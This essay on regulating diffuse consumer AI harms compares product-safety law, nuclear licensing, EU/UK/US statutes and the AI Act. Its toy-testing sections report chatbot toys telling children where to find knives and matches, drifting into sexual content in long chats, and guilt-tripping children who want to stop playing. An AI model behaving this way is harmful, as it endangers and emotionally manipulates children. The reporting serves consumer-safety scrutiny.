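# Regulating AI harms spread across millions of everyday consumer uses

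## Diffuse harm, catastrophic harm and two styles of regulation

Consumer artificial intelligence (AI) means the chatbots, search assistants, image generators and similar products that people use at home, at school and at work. Most of them run on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into many different products. A typical use, such as finding a recipe or getting help with a letter, is harmless. A few uses go wrong, and with more than a billion users, even a few in every million is a lot of people. One proposal for dealing with these harms is to govern AI roughly as the law governs toys, toasters and drain cleaner. Much of the debate about AI safety has instead focused on single disasters, for which the usual comparison is nuclear power.

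A diffuse harm is rare or small in any one use but large in total because there are so many uses. Household bleach is an example. Nearly every bottle is used without incident, but now and then a toddler drinks some, or someone mixes it with an acid cleaner and breathes the gas. These injuries happen one household at a time and rarely make the news. A catastrophic harm is a very large harm from one event or one linked chain of events, such as the failure of a dam above a town after it has held for decades.

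AI can cause both kinds of harm. A chatbot that gives a parent the wrong dose of a fever medicine is a diffuse risk, like the bleach, while an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a power grid is a catastrophic one, like the dam.

### Counting expected harm

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, up from the 900 million that CTV News reported for late February 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's Gemini app has passed one billion monthly users, a gain of 350 million in a year. These figures should not be added together, since many people use both products and a monthly count includes people whom a weekly count misses.

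A simple formula turns an audience into an amount of harm:

expected harm = users × uses per user × probability of harm per use × severity

Multiplying the first two terms gives the exposure, the number of occasions on which the harm could occur. Severity can be in any unit, such as deaths or dollars, and setting it to one gives a count of cases. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), a philosophical paper on how AI could bring about an irrecoverable disaster, distinguishes four meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. The formula uses the fourth. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a medical chatbot that gives incorrect advice 1% of the time. If the average liability claim costs $500,000, each consultation has an expected cost of $5,000.

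If each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users has ten conversations a week, and one conversation in a million does someone serious harm, then 12 billion conversations a week lead to 12,000 cases of serious harm, or 624,000 a year. Only the number of users is a real figure. The one-in-a-million rate is a guess, and the total is proportional to it, so a rate of one in a hundred million would give 6,240 cases a year. At the higher rate, an individual user's risk is about one in 1,900 a year, which most people would not notice in their own lives or among their friends.

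If there were a 1% chance each year of an event that kills a million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, although the actual toll would be zero in almost every year. Serious harms and deaths are different units, so the totals can't be compared directly, but the expected deaths would match if about one in 62 of the serious harms were fatal. On these numbers, neither problem is obviously bigger, and quite small changes in the guesses would make either one much larger than the other.

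### Many people at small risk

The same arithmetic appears in epidemiology. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, argued that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. His clearest example was Down's syndrome. The risk rises steeply with the mother's age, from 0.7 per thousand births among mothers under 30 to 13.1 per thousand at ages 40 to 44, and higher after that. Yet mothers under 30 accounted for 51% of the cases in Rose's data, and mothers aged 40 and over for 13%, because the younger group had 78% of the babies.

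There are therefore two ways to prevent disease. A "high-risk" strategy finds susceptible people and protects them. A population strategy lowers everyone's exposure a little, and the gains can be surprisingly large. Rose calculated from the Framingham heart study in the United States that lowering blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury across the whole population would cut deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%.

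The drawback is what Rose called the prevention paradox: a measure that greatly benefits a population does little for each person in it. Most people who wear a seat belt would have been fine without it that year. Similarly, in the chatbot example, halving the assumed rate of harm would prevent 312,000 cases a year, but the average user's yearly risk would only fall from one in 1,900 to one in 3,800. Few users would switch chatbots for a reduction that small. Rose thought people had little motive to adopt such measures for their own sake, and if the same is true of AI users, then customers alone will not push companies very hard to reduce rare harms. This is a fairly good argument for having some regulation of diffuse harm, but it does not establish which kind.

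Rose also warned that when a preventive measure reaches everybody, its side effects multiply too, and advocates of AI safety measures ought to take this seriously. In a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, the treatment seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though its rate of fatal complications was only about one in a thousand a year. A chatbot that refuses all questions about medicines would prevent some wrong doses but leave some people without information they needed, and both effects scale with the same billion users. Rose put the burden of proof on people who want to add a new protective intervention, and was more relaxed about removing a harmful exposure that had only recently appeared. On that view, making a company withdraw a harmful new feature should take less evidence than making every company add a layer of refusals.

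How far the argument applies depends on how the risk is distributed. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, found Rose's pattern in a population sample followed for 29 years. Most dementia cases arose among people at normal risk, and most people at high risk never developed the disease. But *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, which compares ways of reducing smoking, points out that when many of the cases arise in a high-risk group, targeting that group can be more efficient.

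Whether it makes sense to target high-risk users depends on how much higher their risk is. If 1% of users face ten times the ordinary risk, they account for about 9% of cases, so a programme aimed only at them would miss about 91%. If they face a hundred times the ordinary risk, they account for about half. AI probably causes both widespread and concentrated harms. Wrong doses could reach anyone who looks up a medicine, while emotional dependence on a companion chatbot (one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support) may well affect a few users much more than the rest. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer on AI legislation (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), singles out children and adolescents as particularly vulnerable to psychological harm. For harms like that, special protection for minors could do more than a small improvement for everyone.

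### What expected totals leave out

Even if a regulator could reliably estimate the expected harm from wrong doses and from a grid attack, and the two were equal, the same law might not suit both. Curl and Rozenshtein sort interventions by whether they act before or after harm occurs. Licences, testing before release and limits on what a model can do act before harm, while incident reports and orders to take content down act after it. Liability, a court's power to make a company pay for an injury it caused, does both, because it compensates the victim afterwards and gives companies a reason to take care beforehand.

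Some argue that rules imposed before harm occurs are worth more where the harm is hard to undo, as with a physical injury or an election swung by a faked video. Reversibility is difficult to apply to diffuse harm, though, because the answer differs for the victim and for society. A fatal wrong dose is as irreversible for the child who receives it as a catastrophe would be. But when harm is diffuse, society can still fix the product before most of the other possible victims use it. A catastrophe may allow no such correction, and a sufficiently bad one could destroy the institutions that would have made it. Speed matters for a similar reason. A remedy that takes six months can help against a slow harm but not against an attack that is over in an afternoon.

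Diffuse harms also give regulators more chance to learn. With 12,000 serious cases a week, even a reporting system that caught one case in a hundred would produce 120 reports in its first week. Regulators could see what was going wrong, try a rule, and check whether the number fell. Catastrophes offer almost no such chance. If the true risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the probability of a decade without one is about 90%. If the true risk is 0.1%, the probability is about 99%. Ten quiet years are therefore nearly as likely under the higher risk as under the lower one, so it would be a mistake to treat them as reassurance. Waiting for the first catastrophe would settle the question, but only after a million people had died.

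Learning from diffuse harm is not automatic either. Rose observed that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers who compared the sick with the healthy would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because both groups would smoke equally. The effects of a chatbot that everybody uses could go unnoticed for the same reason. Curl and Rozenshtein also object on moral grounds to relying on experience, because later improvements in the law are little consolation to the people whose injuries prompted them. They still want the law to rely partly on experience, because rules written in advance require someone to predict the harm, and with a technology that has so many uses, the predictions will often be wrong or the rules too broad.

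Compensating victims after the fact is difficult for both catastrophic harms and small, widespread ones. A company can pay one injured customer or ten thousand, but if courts valued a life at $5 million, a million deaths would come to $5 trillion, which no company could pay. Damages beyond the point of bankruptcy add no deterrent, because a firm cannot lose more than it has. Curl and Rozenshtein note that a system built on lawsuits can also leave out people who cannot afford lawyers, and groups whose losses are large in total but individually too small to justify a case. Under rules that apply before harm occurs, developers pay to comply and typically pass the cost on to their customers, so all users pay a little and fewer of them get hurt.

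Finally, the totals don't show whether the harms are independent, meaning that one case doesn't make another more likely. If the 624,000 yearly cases were independent, the total would typically vary by only about 800 either way, which is steady enough for insurers and courts to plan for. They cannot plan the same way for the imagined disaster, which causes no deaths for perhaps a century and then a million at once.

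AI does not fit neatly into the distinction between diffuse and catastrophic harm, and this is probably the weakest point in the comparison with household goods. A company may run the same chatbot model for all its users and update it for all of them at once, whereas bottles of bleach in different kitchens do not all change overnight. Suppose a faulty update raised the rate of serious harm tenfold for one week. That week there would be 120,000 cases worldwide instead of 12,000. They would look like separate mishaps to the families concerned, although the company's engineers would be dealing with a single failure. Central control also means that one correction can reach everyone as quickly as the fault did.

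### Harms that add up and harms that interact

The total so far is a sum of separate cases, but some harms may also change the conditions under which others occur. Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk concerns this possibility. Both terms refer to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which is a much higher bar than the million deaths above.

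Decisive risk is the possibility that an abrupt, large-scale event will cause an existential catastrophe, typically through an AI system far more capable than people. Kasirzadeh treats this as the conventional view and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who does not count "any combination of events that is bad in sum" as an existential catastrophe. Accumulative risk comes from such combinations. Smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until an event it could otherwise have survived causes it to collapse.

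Kasirzadeh works this through in a thought experiment set in 2040, in which earlier damage turns a blackout into a collapse. Fabricated media have ruined public discussion, insecure household devices give attackers a way in, surveillance has worn down trust in governments, and automation has destabilized the economy. An AI-driven attack then hits power grids on three continents. Already fragile financial markets crash, people who no longer believe official information riot, governments with crises at home fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

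Only some diffuse harm is accumulative risk. Wrong medicine doses, even 624,000 of them, do not generally make one another more likely or weaken the electricity supply. They are separate injuries, and their large total is itself a good reason for regulation. Millions of small deceptions are different, because people who have stopped trusting what they read may also ignore a real emergency warning. The expected-harm formula omits this effect because it treats the severity of each case as fixed, when it might depend on how many other cases came before.

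Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting effects. She replies that this complexity is realistic and is a reason to build monitoring for early warnings and critical thresholds, though such monitoring still needs a lot of development. This is reasonable as a research programme but thin as evidence. The 2040 story shows how a collapse could happen but not how probable it is, and a legislator could not derive a rule for chatbots from it.

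Kasirzadeh's practical recommendation is more convincing. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh wants central control of advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risk, a network of bodies would each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the banking system as a whole. The two systems would operate together.

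### Sale first or permission first

Consumer-product law lets companies sell most goods without government approval. A company that designs a new kettle has to make it safe, usually by following a technical standard, and the authorities check only some products. Post-market surveillance is the collection and analysis of evidence of harm from products already in use. If a kettle turns out to scald people, the maker may have to recall it by repairing, replacing, refunding or removing the ones already sold. Anyone it injured can sue.

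In the United States, the main authority is the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency that sets safety standards, gathers injury data and oversees recalls for thousands of kinds of household and recreational goods. The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires consumer products to be safe and applies where no more specific EU safety law covers a product or risk.

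Nuclear-style law instead imposes controls before any harm occurs. Nobody may run a power reactor without a licence, and to get one the operator must show that the plant can keep its radioactive material contained even when equipment fails. Inspectors then monitor the reactor throughout its life. This approach does not depend on learning from repeated accidents, because they should never happen and no compensation could put things right.

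Requiring approval before use causes delay and expense for safe designs as well as dangerous ones. This is tolerable for reactors, because there are few of them and each does one job. But a general-purpose model does thousands of jobs, and an authority that had to approve each one in advance would either take far too long or approve them in terms too general to mean much. If products can go on sale without approval, some people get hurt before anyone acts. That approach works only if somebody notices the injuries, traces them to the product and can make the company respond.

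The law mixes the two styles. Consumer law has binding standards that apply before sale, and nuclear law has liability rules that apply after an accident. Medicines are the hardest case to fit into a scheme that matches diffuse harm with light rules and catastrophic harm with strict ones. Their side effects are spread over millions of patients at low rates, yet a company generally cannot sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it. Patients cannot judge a drug's safety for themselves, the injuries can be permanent, and doctors have difficulty telling a rare side effect from ordinary illness. Some chatbot harms share these features, so diffuseness alone does not show that ordinary consumer product law is the right model.

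Existing AI laws aimed at catastrophic harm are milder than the nuclear comparison suggests, since they don't require developers to obtain a licence before operating a system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, apply only to large developers of the most advanced models. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, these developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents or face civil penalties.

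## Which AI systems product-safety law already covers

Whether a safety regulator can act against a dangerous chatbot depends on whether the law counts the chatbot as a product. Legislators wrote the definitions mostly with physical goods in mind, and the wording differs between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The differences matter a lot for general-purpose models, because a company can sell the same model in a stuffed bear, in a phone app and on a website, and product-safety law may apply only to the bear.

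### Articles, items and tangible items

The US Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 applies to consumer products, which Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010) defines as "any article, or component part thereof" produced or distributed for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or otherwise. The Act does not define "article". In ordinary English an article is a physical object, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission has spent half a century on products such as cribs and lawnmowers. A regulator that treated a downloaded program as an article would risk a lawsuit, though a lawyer could argue that it is one. The phrase "component part" is more useful to regulators. If a company builds a microphone, a speaker and a connection to a chatbot into a toy, the toy is an article and its software is arguably a component.

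The Act also limits which harms count. One of its purposes is to protect the public against "unreasonable risks of injury", which it defines as risks of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. A product that talks a child into playing with matches could pose such a risk. A child's growing preference for a robot over other children probably wouldn't count, unless a doctor could diagnose the result as an illness.

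The EU's law is broader in almost every respect. The General Product Safety Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/988*) covers any "item" that consumers are likely to use, even if the maker did not intend it for them. It applies whether or not they pay, so being free does not exempt a chatbot. Under Article 6, a safety assessment has to consider several factors, including a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" and the effect of separate items that determine how the product works. The latter describes fairly well a model in a data centre that controls a toy.

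The European Union also addresses mental health, but only explicitly in recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles. Recital 23 calls for assessments of connected products to include "the risk to mental health, especially of vulnerable consumers, in particular children". Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. The articles require products to protect consumers' "health and safety", and a regulator could reasonably read "health" to include mental health, especially as recital 19 repeats the World Health Organization's definition of health as physical, mental and social well-being.

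It is less clear whether a chatbot on its own is an "item", since the definition does not mention software. The Fine Print's *Have You Risk Assessed Your Chatbot?* (2025), a post on a lawyer's blog, interprets the word to include intangible things such as AI applications. But Recital 17 excludes services, and a chatbot that runs on its owner's servers looks a lot like a service. The regulation does cover products that companies supply in the course of a service, however, so a chatbot company could not count on this exclusion.

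Britain's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 is clearer. The law firm Jones Day's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill Receives Royal Assent* (2025) explains that the Act defines a product as a tangible item but lets ministers set requirements for intangible components such as software. It is mainly an enabling law, under which ministers write the detailed rules later. Madders (2025), then a business minister, told Parliament that whether a product presents a risk depends on its intended use and on other conditions of use. The Act limits these other conditions to those that people can reasonably foresee, so it covers misuse that the maker should have expected.

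### One model in three forms

Suppose a company puts the same model into a plush rabbit, a phone app and a website. Based on the wording above, the three statutes would apply roughly as follows.

| Form of sale | US ("article") | EU ("item") | UK ("tangible item") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plush rabbit | Yes | Yes | Yes, including its software |
| Phone app | Doubtful | Arguable | Not by itself |
| Website | Doubtful | Arguable, but may be a service | No |

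Product-safety law covers the rabbit most clearly. The toy's microphone picks up the child's question and sends it to a server, where a model composes an answer for the speaker to play. Most of what could go wrong happens on the server, but the child is holding a physical product, and each statute has some way to take account of the parts that control it. With the app, no physical object changes hands, though British ministers might still be able to regulate an app that a phone's maker installs before sale by treating it as a component of the phone. The website has the weakest connection to a product. Courts that hear injury claims also have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, but they apply liability law and could reach a different answer.

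The statutes are clearest about AI in products like stuffed animals, but presumably very few of OpenAI's users reach its models that way, and most use apps and browsers. This is a problem for anyone who wants product law to deal with diffuse harm.

Updates complicate even the case of the rabbit. If the provider changes the model, every rabbit starts to answer differently, although the toy company has done nothing. According to the European Union's recitals, a software update that substantially modifies a product and affects its safety calls for a new risk assessment. Whoever makes a substantial modification should also take on the manufacturer's duties for the part that changed. On a literal reading, a model provider could become the manufacturer of part of a toy it has never seen. That reading may go too far, but the alternative is to hold a small toy company responsible for changes it did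 not make and may not know about.

### Britain's route through illegal content

British law also covers some chatbots through the Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces. Parliament designed the Act for social networks and search engines, and it fits chatbots badly. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it does not generate pornography. Adding web search to a chatbot can therefore bring it within the Act, even though a wrong dose of fever medicine is just as dangerous whether the chatbot found it on a website or made it up.

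The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers a way to close the gap. It became law on 29 April, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* describes a new section, 216A, which lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or assist "priority offences", the serious crimes listed in the Online Safety Act. The power applies to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, and companies that breach the Online Safety Act face penalties of up to 10% of global revenue. Chatbot companies will have no new duties under this power until ministers make regulations. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reports that the amendment would let ministers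 change any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content, and quotes a critic who objected to the use of such wide powers.

Criminal law may also cover some chatbots. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that the Act makes it an offence to develop or supply chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. When the House of Lords approved an offence of this kind in March, RPC expected the government to oppose it because ministers preferred to extend the Online Safety Act (*Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*).

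All of these measures depend on whether the content is illegal. That works for images of child sexual abuse or messages that encourage suicide, because producing or sending them is a crime. But most diffuse harm comes from lawful words, such as stating the wrong dose of a medicine or telling a five-year-old where the matches are. The Online Safety Act requires the services it already covers to protect children from some legal material, such as posts that promote eating disorders, but section 216A is confined to illegal content and priority offences. Under product law, a regulator would look at whether the product could hurt someone, and the legality of its output would hardly matter.

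### What the toys told testers

Product law applies most directly to chatbot toys, and there is now some evidence about how they behave. Most of it comes from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group that has published a toy safety report every year for four decades. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys but tested only three, because the fourth, a $97 robot, could not hold an internet connection. They tested Grok, a stuffed rocket (unrelated to xAI's chatbot) that Curio markets for children as young as three; Miko 3, a small robot on wheels; and Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy that ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

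The testers asked where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and how to use them. Grok refused to answer most of these questions but suggested looking for plastic bags in a kitchen drawer. Miko 3, with the user's age set to five, gave likely places for plastic bags and matches. Kumma gave locations for knives, pills, matches and bags. When the testers switched it to a model made by Mistral, it also explained step by step how to strike a match, while adding that matches were for grown-ups.

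All three toys mostly deflected questions about sex, drugs and violence early in a conversation, but Kumma's filters failed when testers talked to it for between ten minutes and an hour. Once a tester introduced a sexual topic, the bear went into more and more detail and brought up new themes, including role play between teachers and students. Grok stayed within its limits. Miko 3 retained almost nothing from one question to the next, so testers could not gradually lead it into inappropriate topics. This probably makes the toy duller, but it removes one of the main ways that filters fail. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges.

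Murray and colleagues also tested what happened when a user tried to stop playing. When the tester asked Miko 3 how it would feel if they left, it replied that it would "feel very sad". When a tester wanted to go and play with friends, it started a music video. Miko 3 also awarded "gems" for each day of use, which children could exchange for digital stickers. Grok sometimes responded to a goodbye by suggesting another activity and sometimes let the user leave.

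The first sanction after the report came from a supplier enforcing a contract. According to the news story *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later for violating its policies, and FoloToy temporarily took Kumma off sale. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models directly, but it had let toy companies build products on them if they kept minors safe.

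PIRG tested seven chatbot toys in 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that one of them, Kumma, now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. But the $120 GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to find knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three, gave directions to bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags. The panda and the bunny also gave sexually explicit answers and became less reliable as conversations went on. Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the bunny failed PIRG's tests in 2025. A robotic pet from Ropet photographed a researcher while in a mode that was supposed to prevent this.

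These tests show what the toys can do, but not how often they do it. The testers were adults looking for failures, and some pushed for an hour. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask about sex in the way they did, and they note that a toy may answer the same question differently each time. The harm rate, the number of harms divided by exposure, could therefore be tiny, and nobody can calculate it from ten or so toys. But regulators do not usually wait for a rate when the product is for children. They ban small parts because a toddler could choke on them, without first counting how many toddlers do. A curious four-year-old might well ask where the knives are, which makes the results on that question more worrying than the sexual ones.

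### Withdrawals and sales bans

Retailers were the first to respond to the 2026 tests. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys PIRG flagged by 20 November. Three days later, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found more than 50 on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499. The groups also wanted the companies to warn families who already owned one and offer refunds, since removing a listing doesn't affect toys already sold.

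By early December Amazon had removed most of the AI toys. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, reports that Amazon removed dozens, including some that NBC News had identified in its own tests. In those tests, a plush cat described historical atrocities in graphic detail. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, lists Miko among the affected brands, although Miko says PIRG had found its guardrails the most consistent. Amazon therefore seems to have acted against the whole category, not just the toys that failed. AI companions for adults stayed on sale, and eBay had not made similar removals.

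Amazon now requires brands to get its approval before they sell AI toys. Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI or internet-connected toys that do not meet its certification requirements. Within a few weeks, part of the toy market had moved closer to the rules for medicines, which need approval before they can be sold. But Amazon has no duty to publish its criteria or explain its decisions, whereas a public regulator normally does. Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay, which helped to organize the letter, complained to Giella that it was unclear how the approvals would work. Amazon could also drop the scheme after Christmas.

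Two states have gone further. In September 2026, California's governor signed a four-year moratorium on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16, effective 1 January 2027. New York followed on 24 November with a five-year moratorium, starting on 22 February 2027, that covers certain chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. A toy for 14-year-olds could therefore be illegal in California but legal in New York. Steve Padilla, the state senator behind California's law, described it as a pause to give the state time to work out proper protections. Campaigners in Britain want their government to act as well. J. Paul Wright of Alliance 4 Children told Giella that ministers already have the powers but have not used them. The 2025 Act does at least let ministers write requirements for a toy's software.

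Both moratoriums cover the toy but not the model inside it, so a child who cannot have the talking bear can still talk to the same model on a parent's phone. Restricting the toy still makes some sense, because a three-year-old cannot type, and Murray and colleagues point out that a chatbot toy may be one of the first ways a young child gets information from the internet. The GUARD Act, a bill that US senators introduced in October 2025, would instead ban companies from providing AI companions to minors in any form, according to Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* That would cover far more exposure than a toy ban, but companies would have to find out which users are minors, whereas a toy's packaging usually shows that it is meant for children.

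A moratorium on chatbot toys would keep good ones off the market along with bad ones. Murray and colleagues cite research in which a chatbot improved the results of primary-school children learning English. By Rose's standard for harmful new exposures, a temporary ban is fairly easy to defend for toys that hardly existed three years ago. A ban would be much harder to defend for chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already rely on.

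### Toy standards, speech and attachment

American toys have to meet ASTM F963, an industry standard that Congress made mandatory in 2008. It covers small parts, sharp edges, magnets, batteries, flammability and toxic substances. It limits how loud a toy can be but not what it says. The CPSC's enforcement has the same focus. Of the 498 violation notices for toys that Murray and colleagues counted in the first half of 2025, 65 involved too much lead and 48 involved phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. In autumn 2026, the CPSC announced a recall of robot toys because children might swallow the magnets (*CHE-US Recalls Magnetic Robot Toys Due to Risk of Serious Injury*).

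A talking bear could pass every test in the standard and still explain how to light a match. The CPSC might not have to wait for a new standard, because it can also act against products that create a substantial risk of injury. It would have to show that the risk was real, and a transcript of an adult questioning a bear for an hour is weak evidence. The commission does not appear to have ordered any of the autumn's withdrawals, and Franz, quoted by Daily Voice, called US government action "too slow".

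A company would have trouble escaping children's rules by printing a higher age on the box. Common Sense Media, a group that rates media and technology for families, found cuddly AI toys that were labeled 13+ but had advertisements showing children aged three to eight. Under the US statute, one test is whether consumers commonly recognize a product as intended for children 12 or younger. Under the EU's regulation, authorities also consider whether a product is likely to appeal to children, whatever its maker intended.

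EU rules go further on mental health, at least as written. The 2009 toy directive has detailed requirements for physical, chemical, electrical and similar hazards, while the General Product Safety Regulation could cover the psychological effects of a toy's speech. A new toy safety regulation, adopted in late 2025, explicitly includes children's psychological and mental health and will apply from August 2030. Brookings says the EU's AI Act bans voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children, but the Act's wording more generally prohibits AI that exploits age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm.

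Even so, a toy company that wanted to comply would have few standards to test its products against. A toy sold in the United States may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead, and a laboratory can check that in an afternoon. Nobody has set a comparable limit on how much a robot may protest when a child wants to leave. *You’ve Got A Friend In Me* (2025), an article on AI toys and young children, suggests that international standards organizations could write guidance for products that imitate empathy. Some of that guidance would be easy to draft and test. For example, a standard could forbid toys from expressing sadness when a child says goodbye or from rewarding daily use.

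Attachment itself is harder to regulate because it is not obviously a harm. Children have always loved their teddy bears, and most parents are glad of it. Murray and colleagues argue that a chatbot toy is different because it presents itself as having feelings, whereas an ordinary bear's affection is imagined entirely by the child. Many parents seem to agree. In a poll by Common Sense Media (2026), 22% of parents wanted AI toys to serve as companions and 56% explicitly did not. The group advises against the toys for children aged five and under. But parents' unease is not evidence of injury, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it is too early for long-term studies. Such studies would have to follow for several years children who own these toys, and the moratoriums will make those children harder to find in California and New York.

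## Safety requirements and testing before release

People who want AI tested before release often compare it with ordinary goods. Gil reported in *Microsoft President Says Milk and Washing Machines Face More Safety Regulations* (2026) that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wanted rules on when independent evaluators should review new models before release. Mortimer reported in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (2026) that 52 British MPs and peers called in November 2026 for shops to stop selling chatbot toys until they are proven safe.

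The proof of safety required before sale varies by product. An air fryer can go on sale once its maker declares that it is safe, an American toy also has to pass a laboratory's tests, and a medicine needs permission from a public authority. A proposal to put chatbots through the same checks as medicines and air fryers therefore combines two quite different policies, approval by a public authority and a declaration by the maker.

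### Declaration, laboratory test and licence

A company can check an air fryer without outside help before selling it in the European Union. It lists the hazards, such as shocks, burns and fire, and designs the fryer to control them. Usually it follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Engineers measure how hot the handle gets and run the fryer in ways the instructions forbid. The company puts the results in a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and prints the CE mark on the product. Officials normally see the file only if they ask for it later. A fryer that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

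Since a 2008 reform, the United States has generally required companies that sell products for children aged 12 or under to send samples to a laboratory accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The laboratory tests them against the rules that apply, such as the limit on lead, and the company issues a certificate based on the results. The company must repeat the testing at regular intervals and after any product change that could affect the results. The laboratory tests only for compliance with these rules, so a product can pass even if it has a hazard that no rule covers.

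A public authority decides whether a medicine can be sold. An American drug company typically tests a new drug in the laboratory and in animals, then in a few dozen people, then in a few hundred patients, and finally in several hundred to several thousand. The Food and Drug Administration reviews the data, often for most of a year, and approves the drug for a particular use if the benefits outweigh the risks. It may accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would reject in a cold remedy. No authority makes this kind of judgement about an air fryer, and the maker does not have to show that people need it.

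Under the rules for air fryers, the company behind a talking bear could write its own risk assessment, sign a declaration and have the bear back in shops within weeks. A laboratory test would need a standard for what a toy may say, and the American toy standard doesn't cover speech. Under the rules for medicines, the company would have to run trials with children and show that the bear benefits them. That would take years, and most toys, talking or not, would fail.

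### The AI Act as product law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, shares much of its structure with the rules for products such as air fryers. A provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, first states the system's intended purpose, including the uses described in its instructions and advertising. That purpose largely determines how strict the rules are. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and assisting in robotic surgery.

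The provider of a high-risk system must identify and reduce the risks of the system's intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The JRC, the Commission's research service, lists further requirements for data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider also needs a quality management system, a set of procedures for meeting these requirements consistently. It then assesses whether the system complies, signs a declaration that it does, and applies the CE mark. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, the provider may do the assessment itself. The strictest level of regulation short of a ban therefore relies mostly on self-assessment, the mildest of the three controls, although an AI system inside a medical device may well need an outside assessor.

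Classifying a product by its intended purpose works well for an air fryer, which is made to cook food. A general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses, and its provider can describe it as just a helpful assistant. A parent might ask it how much fever medicine to give a child, though the provider may not have intended any medical use. The duty to consider foreseeable misuse does not solve this, because it applies only to systems already classified as high-risk. Millions of people could predictably ask a chatbot about medicines without making it high-risk.

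A talking toy bear might not count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. AI can count as high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a regulated product, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed that term. Software now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only assist users or add convenience do not qualify. A model that makes a toy talk is meant to entertain, so it probably isn't a safety component, even if safety depends on what it says. The bear could still be high-risk if the law treated the toy itself as an AI system and toy law required an outside assessment of it.

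For ordinary consumer chatbots, the EU AI Act mainly requires disclosure. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. The Act also bans some practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Companies that develop general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most capable models have extra duties aimed at large-scale risks. None of these rules requires a company to show before release that its chatbot gives correct medication doses.

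The amendments also changed the timetable. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure that users are dealing with AI; marking of synthetic content by newly released systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent; marking by older systems |
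| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

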